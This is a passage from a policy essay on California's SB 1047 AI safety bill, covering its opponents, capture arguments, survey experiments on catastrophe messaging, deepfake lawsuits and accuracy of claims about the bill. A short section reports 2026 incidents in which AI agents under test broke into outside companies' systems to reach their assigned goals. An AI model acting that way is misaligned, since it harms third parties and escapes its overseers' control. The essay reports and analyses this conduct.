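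The founders were real and many of their companies were small, but wealthy organizations helped them. Y Combinator invests in startups, and about half of those it was supporting were working on AI. a16z told Wiener that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Through their investments, both firms had a good understanding of what founders feared and a financial reason to share that fear.

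Midha's remarks came from an a16z podcast, which the firm published as an article on June 19. He ended by telling listeners to read the bill, call their member of the Assembly, and post about it online, because legislators pay attention to Twitter. The firm also set up a website against the bill. Wiener responded on July 1 with his open letter, and later that month defended the bill in person at Y Combinator's headquarters. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, told the San Francisco Chronicle afterward that he had not changed his mind.

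By mid-September, an *Open Letter* asking for a veto listed 228 signatures, a few of them duplicates. Most were from founders, investors and engineers, including partners at a16z. Academics such as Stoica and Stanford's Surya Ganguli also signed, as did Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who both supported the bill.

### From an op-ed to Congress

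The opponents' most useful ally was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. On August 6 Fortune published an op-ed by Li (2024) under a headline calling her "the Godmother of AI". Li called the bill "well-meaning" but said it would hurt universities and "little tech" the most. She argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would make programmers hesitate to build on a model that someone might turn off. Li granted that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but she worried that students and researchers would lose the open models they study, and that universities would come under the law if public funding ever let them build larger ones.

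The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the op-ed the next day in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Lofgren's letter to Wiener, also from that day, made the same two points about liability and kill switches.

On August 15 Lofgren and seven other Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, but said the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit".

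Pelosi followed a day later. In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the former Speaker called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She mostly relied on other people's judgment, linking to Lofgren's letter, the letter from the eight members and Li's op-ed. "I refer interested parties to Stanford scholar Fei-Fei Li", she wrote. Some people suspected another motive, since Wiener wanted Pelosi's seat and might have to run against her daughter for it. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

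Garrison Lovely noted in Jacobin that the eight members had also prominently cited Li's op-ed. He objected that neither Fortune nor the politicians mentioned her billion-dollar AI startup, which a16z had invested in. Fortune's author note described her only as a computer scientist known as the "Godmother of AI". Readers who took her for a disinterested academic should have been told about the investment, though it doesn't make her arguments wrong.

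Business groups then cited the politicians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom on August 22 that it shared many of Lofgren's and Khanna's concerns, and NetChoice's letter, from eight groups, quoted the members of Congress directly. A computer scientist, nine Democrats in Congress and many trade associations were in agreement that month, but they were not all independent sources, because several were repeating the same few arguments.

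Lofgren, at least, had done her own work. Her first letter cited research on open models and the federal report, and her committee's staff analyzed the August amendments. She and Eshoo then wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that Wiener had made "great improvements". They liked the whistleblower protections, CalCompute and the new public reporting, but still opposed the bill. On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2024) named Li as one of three experts who would help lead the state's work on AI guardrails.

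### Where the AI companies stood

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. They wanted safety rules to come from the federal government and to target people who misuse AI, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. Their interests differed, however. Meta gave its models away and had the most to fear from liability for modified copies, while OpenAI sold access to models kept on servers it controlled.

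Anthropic first said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it, and asked him to drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a reprint of the Chronicle's report, says Wiener agreed to that and to several other changes, including tighter limits on suing a company before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which The Hill's *'We have no peers'* later described as "lukewarm support". Musk was the only head of a leading AI company to endorse the bill outright.

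### Was it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies gain control of the rules and use them for their own benefit. Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture", arguing that big companies could afford lobbyists to shape its definitions. Shivani Mitra, the chief executive of Nous Research, told Newsom the bill was an attempt at capture "by powerful monopolies".

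Wiener told Tech Brew (2024) that Mitra's argument was "very, very off-base". He said Meta and Google were opposing the bill, which nobody would expect if it served them. This is a good answer to Mitra, since the largest companies wrote to lawmakers against SB 1047.

It is a weaker answer to Midha, whose argument does not depend on a plot. A company can dislike a law and still gain from it if the law hurts its rivals more. This usually happens because small companies can't afford the lawyers and auditors that every company has to pay for. But SB 1047 exempted nearly all small companies, and a company that could spend $100 million on computing for a single model could probably afford an auditor too.

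The AI Alliance, a group of companies and university labs that favor open development, warned that the bill would make startups more dependent on proprietary systems. If Meta had stopped publishing Llama, some of its users would have had to buy access to models from OpenAI or Google. Those companies would have profited from a law they had fought. This argument depends on what Meta would have done, and Meta had a strong incentive to sound pessimistic before the vote.

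Lofgren and Eshoo gave the best reply to Wiener's argument that the bill exempted small companies. If only a few major firms had to comply, they wrote, there was a real danger that "these firms can influence regulatory processes to protect their power". An agency that regulates a handful of companies will hear mostly from those companies and depend on them for expertise. A startup that might cross the threshold in five years is unlikely to send anyone to the agency's hearings. Ng similarly argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that vague requirements give opponents of open source something to lobby over. The final bill left plenty of room for lobbying, since a state agency was to revise the computing thresholds every year and write rules for audits.

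Anthropic had already shown that a company the bill would regulate could get it rewritten. But Anthropic used its influence to remove a proposed regulator and limit the attorney general's power to sue, which would have helped its competitors just as much.

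## The case that catastrophe was the wrong target, and experiments on whether it distracts

Some critics of SB 1047 wanted more AI regulation. They thought AI was already harming people through discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation, and that warnings about catastrophe drew attention and legislation away from those harms. The argument predated the bill and came mostly from AI ethics researchers. Trade groups with quite different aims took it up later.

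### The argument before SB 1047

In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton soon went public with his own fears. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that people should focus on the risks that were "real and here now", which experts had been warning about for years.

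The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction came out two weeks later. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, asked whether the threat was as pressing as the pandemic, the war in Ukraine or climate change. It argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centers and hand everything over to governments. That is a good point against the executives, but it leaves out a common view among people who worry about AI, which is that the dangerous systems are several years away and that useful rules and tests also take several years to develop.

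The best-known version of this case was a June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that fear of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which brings tech firms investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also argued that this fear lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists made a similar complaint and also blamed reporters who invite predictions of catastrophe.

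SB 1047 was a fair test of the idea that talk of doom weakens the case for regulation, and the result was evidence against it. People worried about catastrophe helped write a bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed, and trade groups attacked it by calling catastrophe hypothetical. The editors' point about who gets heard is better supported, since scientists, executives and investors did most of the talking until unions and actors joined in.

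The philosopher Huw Price answered the editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives the example of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, whose loss killed seven people. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers thought the risk was closer to one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, taken from commercial aviation, of about one serious accident in ten million flights. So anyone who dismisses the risk of extinction has to be extremely sure, and Price doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to be.

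Price discusses a known weakness of the rule. If tiny probabilities matter, a person can block almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Even so, his rule shows only that somebody should be working on the problem, not how many hours a legislature should take away from deepfakes. Price would rather have one community work on both kinds of risk. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), an article for Time, also argued that worrying about doomsday was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

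### Calling the bill's harms hypothetical

By April 2024 opponents of SB 1047 were arguing that catastrophe was the wrong target. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, granted in its letter *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) that the bill's authors were worried about harmful uses of AI, but complained that the bill "misdirects this anxiety".

Zoe Lofgren gave the argument more weight in her August letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. She described the bill as "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job loss. She wrote that there was "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation but little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties.

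Wiener (2024) replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that existential risks were not the bill's focus. It dealt with harms he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)", such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that could shut down the power grid or the banks. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon.

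Four days later, the eight House members from California revised the criticism. Roll Call quotes them as saying the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Adding "extreme misuse scenarios" made the description fairer, because most of the critical harms listed in the bill involved extreme misuse.

The trade groups were blunter. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet misused a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. This was true, but it is a strange test for a law meant to prevent mass casualties, because the law could meet it only after some had occurred. The letter also quoted research concluding that models like ChatGPT cannot learn new skills on their own and therefore pose no existential threat. Supporters of the bill, however,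 were mostly worried about later, more powerful models.

"Hypothetical" can mean that a harm has never happened, or that there is no good reason to expect it. Lofgren and NetChoice were right that the harms had not happened. Wiener's evidence was about whether to expect them, and Lofgren and NetChoice did little to answer it in their letters. Newsom drew a similar contrast in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) when he praised other bills for dealing with "current, rapidly evolving risks".

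### What catastrophe might distract from

The claim that catastrophe is a distraction combines at least three claims:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination or deepfakes.
- **News space:** stories about catastrophe take the place of stories about present harms.
- **Legislative effort:** lawmakers who spend their time on catastrophe pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms.

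Any of these could be true without the others. For example, readers might stay just as worried about biased hiring software even if newspapers stopped covering it.

The day after the veto, Evelina Ayrapetyan, a research fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote in *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) that SB 1047 had much of the national spotlight while other important AI bills had "largely flown under the radar". She was probably right about the spotlight. But a bill about summaries of training data might not have made national news in any year, so the lack of attention to other bills doesn't show that SB 1047 took news space from them. To check that, someone would have to look at what newspapers printed.

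### California's other AI bills of 2024

Legislative effort is easier to examine because California considered both kinds of bill in the same session. Wiener told Lofgren that the legislature had begun with more than 50 AI bills and that about 30 were still moving in August. He explained that Congress often passes related proposals as one package, but California usually considers them separately, so nobody expected a single bill to cover every harm.

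These were among the main bills on present harms:

| Bill | What it would do | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2839 | Ban deceptive AI-altered content about candidates and elections close to a vote, and let people who receive it sue | Signed |
| AB 2655 | Make large platforms block or label such content | Signed |
| AB 1836 | Let people sue over unauthorized digital replicas of dead performers | Signed |
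| AB 2013 | Make developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data | Signed |
| AB 2930 | Make developers and users of automated decision tools assess their effects, to prevent discrimination | No final vote |

Supporters of the election bills said they were defending democracy, and AB 2655 was formally named the Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act. The replica bills were about performers' control over their own voices and faces. Jacqui Irwin, who wrote AB 2013, presented it as a way "to build consumer confidence". None of these arguments required people to imagine a future disaster.

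AB 2013 passed 75–0 in the Assembly and 38–0 in the Senate. Ayrapetyan points out that lawmakers had first narrowed it to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The original version also covered automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. She thought the legislature had removed the part that mattered most, because biased decision systems were already affecting people's lives.

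AB 2930 dealt with those systems directly. It was framed around civil rights and listed many characteristics, such as race, disability and sexual orientation, on which the tools must not discriminate. Its duties were rather like SB 1047's. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, much of the bill was meant to make companies think through the design and testing of their tools before release. Microsoft and the business software company Workday supported it at that stage, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The Service Employees International Union's California branch and several privacy and technology groups wanted amendments before they would support it.

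In August, amendments limited the bill to employment, exempted government bodies and took away the attorney general's power to sue, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On August 31, Senator Umberg asked to move the bill to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the move came about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned for the year.

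The history of the discrimination bill suggests that something other than distraction stopped it, although the timing fits the distraction claim, since SB 1047 had received its final vote two days earlier. An earlier version, AB 331, died in early 2024, months before the main fight over SB 1047, and a later one, AB 1018, failed in September 2025, a year after the veto. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) says that the industry's concerns helped to defeat AB 1018. By then its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had been trying to pass such a bill for three years, as LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* reports. Ayrapetyan doesn't blame SB 1047 for the legislature's trouble with these systems either. She says that lawmakers lacked expertise and that rules are hard to design for systems used in so many fields.

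This test is confounded, because California was considering another frontier AI bill in 2025 and campaigners have limited time. The service employees' union, for example, cared about both SB 1047 and AB 2930, and nobody knows how it would otherwise have used the time it spent on SB 1047. Still, industry opposition explains all three failures, and Wiener told Lofgren that several companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other bills.

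Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, supported SB 1047 but had a related worry. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he feared that if the bill passed, legislators would be tempted to think, "Great, AI has been taken care of", when deepfake pornography and political ads would still need attention. California's later record is mildly reassuring. The state enacted a frontier safety law in September 2025, and a year later Newsom signed laws to protect children from chatbots.

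The argument about limited effort did gain support outside California. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* describes how policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. It supports that shift because resources were limited and other risks were more urgent, but adds that policymakers still needed to understand the existential threat, which leaves some room for work on catastrophe.

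### The deepfake laws in court

The election laws were challenged in court almost immediately. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire online, posted a video, labeled as parody, in which an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Newsom denounced it, and on September 17 he announced on X, "I just signed a bill to make this illegal" (quoted in Engadget's *Judge blocks new California law barring distribution of election-related AI deepfakes*). Kohls's lawyers say in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they sued within minutes.

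According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), a legislator introduced AB 2839 in February, months before the video appeared. But the video made the law look like a governor's revenge on a comedian.

On October 2 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law while the case continued. The Associated Press (2024) reported that he agreed deepfakes posed significant risks but said the law acted as "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck the law down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way available. Mendez accepted that fair elections were a compelling interest, but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect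 them. It punished deepfakes that might harm a candidate but not ones that flattered them, and it let candidates post altered videos of themselves if they added a disclaimer.

California argued that satirists were free to post if they labeled their work. The judge answered that labels ruin the joke, and Bloomberg Law quoted him in its headline, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025). He also found the law too vague. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, he noted that the state could not say whether Kohls's video broke the law, which was awkward for the state after Newsom's post.

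Part of the ruling complicates the contrast between real and hypothetical harms. California had compared AB 2839 to defamation law, but Mendez replied that AB 2839 punished content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, which he called "speculative and prophylactic rather than remedial or concrete". Critics had said much the same of SB 1047. Election deepfakes existed in 2024, but the damage they might do to an election was still a prediction.

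AB 2655, the law for platforms, failed for a different reason. Mendez ruled on August 5, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025) that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post (The Washington Times, 2025). He did not decide the free-speech question, and Legal Newsline reported that the ruling covered only X and Rumble. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs between January and March 2026.

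Other states have had the same difficulty. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge in Montana ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's deepfake law.

The training-data law, AB 2013, has done better so far, and took effect on January 1, 2026. Musk's company xAI had sued to stop it, arguing that it violated the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a judge refused in March to suspend the law, criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and in July the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, filed a brief on the value of transparency, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Musk supported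 the bill on catastrophic harm, but his companies went to court against two of the laws on present harms.

Laws against present harms aren't necessarily easier to write than laws against future ones, even though present harms are easier to prove. The deepfake laws restricted political speech, which American courts protect more strongly than almost anything else. SB 1047 mostly regulated testing and security. It might also have faced constitutional objections, but it never reached a court.

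### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of catastrophe draws public concern away from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not pick a hypothesis to suit the results.

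They ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, on either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

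Participants then rated different outcomes. The main questions were whether AI was capable of causing a harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If warnings about extinction distract people, those who read them should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group does. The estimated effects of the existential headlines were:

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
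|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark effects that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, a few will look true by chance.

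The existential headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. Almost every estimate for immediate harms also rose, though most of those increases could easily be chance. The one drop was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That drop narrowly missed the usual cutoff for significance after correction (p = 0.051), so it is worth taking seriously. But the third experiment, which had more people, showed a small increase. Based on its published numbers, the margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, which makes a drop of more than 0.2 points unlikely.

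People were also more worried about immediate harms than catastrophic ones to begin with. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They thought either kind of harm would have about the same impact if it happened.

Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured reactions to a single reading of five headlines, and a year of alarming coverage might have a different effect. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and the researchers balanced the samples only for ideology and gender.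 The article also uses "existential" and "catastrophic" fairly loosely, so it doesn't show whether a story about a biological weapon, the kind of harm SB 1047 covered, affects readers differently from one about human extinction.

More importantly, participants could give every harm a ten, whereas editors and legislators have to divide limited space and time among harms. The experiments therefore test the claim about public concern, but not the claims about news space and legislative effort.

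### Campaigners test their own messages

Some people who worry about extinction have come to doubt the value of talking about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners will mobilize more people by talking about jobs and children. The four are campaigners themselves, working for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want public pressure for rules on AI and count themselves among those "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger".

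An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

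Trippenbach and colleagues say the result is partly psychological, since people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. They add that web search data showed very little interest in "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when news stories linked a chatbot to a teenager's suicide.

The ranking is believable, but the claim about mobilizing people needs more support. Respondents said which messages they found compelling, but the researchers did not check whether anyone then signed a petition or called a legislator. In the team's own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also lower a whole theme's average, as a line about AI being "a good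 therapist" did for mental health.

The most relevant result for SB 1047 is the middling score for weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to the harms the bill targeted. It scored higher than existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So supporters who talked about biological weapons instead of extinction probably chose the better message, even if talking about jobs and children would have worked better still.

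AI ethicists feared that talk of extinction would distract the public from present harms, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public was hard to interest in extinction. The researchers want to use present harms to build support for rules that would also reduce the extreme risks. If they succeed, an ethicist might reasonably wonder whether the resulting laws would do much about jobs.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

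During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three companies during security tests. In an August post on Techdirt, Mike Masnick objects to calling these agents "rogue". He argues that they were pursuing the goals people had given them, and that hacking turned out to be a way to reach them.

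Neither incident came near the scale of the bill's critical harms, and neither is evidence about biological weapons or extinction. But two items on SB 1047's list involved AI systems carrying out cyberattacks or committing serious crimes with little human oversight. An opponent could call that science fiction in 2024, but after July 2026 the open question was how much damage such an attack could do. Masnick's reading makes this more worrying, because an agent could cause that damage without rebelling against anyone.

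## Was the bill described accurately?

SB 1047 kept changing, so the fair way to check a claim about it is to read the version in print on the day the claim was made. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the date of each version.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, examined four claims opponents made about the bill: that developers would have to guarantee safety, that they could go to jail for mistakes, that a "kill switch" would end open-source AI, and that the law would cover startups and academics. The article is mostly right, but it is sometimes too generous to the bill's earlier drafts, and it didn't examine supporters' claims in the same way.

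Four versions of the bill matter most. The wording of the first two comes from the California Legislature's June 5 text, which shows the deleted words next to the new ones.

| Text | Safety standard | Perjury penalty | Shutdown clause covered | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous capabilities | Yes | Copies on computers held by "a person" | None |
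| June 5 | "Reasonable assurance" | Yes | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator | $100 million for new models |
| June 20 | "Reasonable assurance" | Yes | "A covered model", plus derivatives the developer controls | $100 million for new models |
| Final | "Reasonable care" | No | Models and derivatives the developer controls | $100 million for new models, $10 million for fine-tuned ones |

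### Did developers have to guarantee safety?

Brookings quotes opponents who said developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called that "virtually impossible". a16z said the bill required developers "to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the dangers it listed.

This claim was false from June 5 onward. By then the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and said that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". *Lies and deception*, an article by Lovely and a co-author, points out that the definition was already in the text when a16z made its claim.

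But Lovely is wrong that the bill "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance. The May text offered developers a "limited duty exemption" from most of the rules if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes how the June amendments softened that standard. The word "prove" therefore exaggerated a standard that was in the May bill.

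The claim was still an exaggeration, because the exemption was optional. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* called it an escape clause. A developer that could not meet the exemption's standard could still train and release a model by following the safety rules, but its safety protocol had to name tests that would meet the same standard.

The California Chamber of Commerce missed this when it argued that developers could not train frontier models at all, because they had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it but could not know without training it. The conclusion doesn't follow, but the timing was odd. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that it was confusing, and the committee deleted the exemption in June.

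The same staff, who strongly favored the bill, also used the word "guaranteeing." They wrote that the original developer would be responsible for guaranteeing a model's safety even after someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original computing power, and they were not sure this was possible. OpenAI said that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to leaked figures, it had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The staff used "guaranteeing" loosely, but the problem they found, that developers would be responsible for models other people had changed, was more serious than the one in the slogan.

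Andreessen Horowitz also made a better argument in its August 2 letter to Wiener. It quoted the line about certainty and complained that the bill explained only what "reasonable assurance" was not. The August amendments replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", which courts have applied for centuries, and listed factors for judging it. Brookings thinks the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable.

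### Could a mistake have sent someone to jail?

Y Combinator warned in its June letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings quotes an even more extreme version of this claim, in which the proposed Frontier Model Division would jail people "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

At the time, the bill required a senior officer of the company to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's precautions would fail. In California, perjury means willfully stating as true something you know is false. Wiener replied to Y Combinator that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". He was right, because an officer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have made a knowingly false statement.

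a16z had made a more careful claim, that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". Wiener and Lovely both call this misleading because only liars risked prosecution. It was literally true, though. The legislature's own summary of the June 5 text says that the bill would expand "the scope of the crime of perjury".

In its August letter, a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury but argued that officers would have to swear to matters of judgment and might be prosecuted for leaving out some dire but unlikely consequence. They could be prosecuted only if they knew their statement was false, so the fear was mostly unfounded, though Brookings notes that some people worried about an ambitious prosecutor. a16z's better argument was that, in practice, lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk and the state would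 learn very little from the certificates.

Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certificate became a "statement of compliance", subject to the existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. Brookings doubts that the change made much practical difference, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions.

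### The kill switch

The dispute over the shutdown clause is the hardest of the four to judge. Fei-Fei Li wrote in August that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community", because nobody can shut down a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener had already replied to similar claims in July. He wrote that, in his view, the bill had never required a developer to be able to shut down derivatives it no longer controlled, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

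Brookings largely sides with Wiener on the early drafts, which it says "unambiguously required developer control", but the May text doesn't support that. It defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without saying which person. A reader could take "a person" to mean only the developer or anyone at all.

The June 5 text named the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also had an exception for models that the owner licenses to everyone on the same terms, as open-source developers do. But the exception did not use the words "open source", and the Chamber of Commerce reasonably complained that it was hard to interpret.

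On June 20 the legislature rewrote the definition to list the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so a downloaded copy outside the developer's control seemed to be exempt. But the phrase "a covered model" was not limited to models the developer controlled. a16z relied on that omission when it wrote that the requirement applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not".

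That was a defensible reading of a badly drafted clause, but a court would probably have rejected it. By a16z's own account, judges consult a law's legislative history when its words are ambiguous, and the committee's staff had written that "the open source community can rest easy". Still, a company deciding whether to give away a $100 million model would not want to depend on a judge reading a committee report. Li's "devastate" and Wiener's "crystal clear" were both too strong. The August amendments resolved the ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer" to the second item.

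a16z also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches, much as they exploit backdoors in encryption. This assumes that the switch would be inside the model. The committee's staff wrote that a developer could instead build it into the hardware that trains or runs the model.

The July text gave some grounds for Li's other worry, that programmers would avoid a model that someone might turn off. The attorney general could ask a court to order a model fully shut down or even deleted, and businesses that depended on the model would have lost it. The August amendments removed explicit mention of both remedies.

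The bill could still have threatened open models through its duty of care. Brookings cites evidence that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model with safeguards so easy to remove was not reasonable care. Opponents concerned about open models would have had a stronger argument if they had focused on this duty rather than the kill switch.

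### Startups and universities

Whether the bill covered small developers depended largely on the version. The May text set no minimum cost. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. Training gets cheaper and more efficient every year, so someone who predicted in May that the bill would eventually reach startups was reading it correctly. The June 5 amendments added a $100 million minimum, which largely answered that objection.

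Opponents kept making it. In its August letter, a16z made three claims about fine-tuning that need separate treatment.

It wrote that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This was accurate in a narrow sense, although Brookings lists it as a misrepresentation. From June 20, a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, which is beyond most startups. But the price would fall, and because the bill set no minimum cost, a model fine-tuned with the same number of operations for $3 million would still have been covered. The new Frontier Model Division could also have changed the threshold starting in 2027.

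The second claim, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, was false. The bill classed a lightly modified copy as a "covered model derivative", but its duties applied to developers, defined as those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold.

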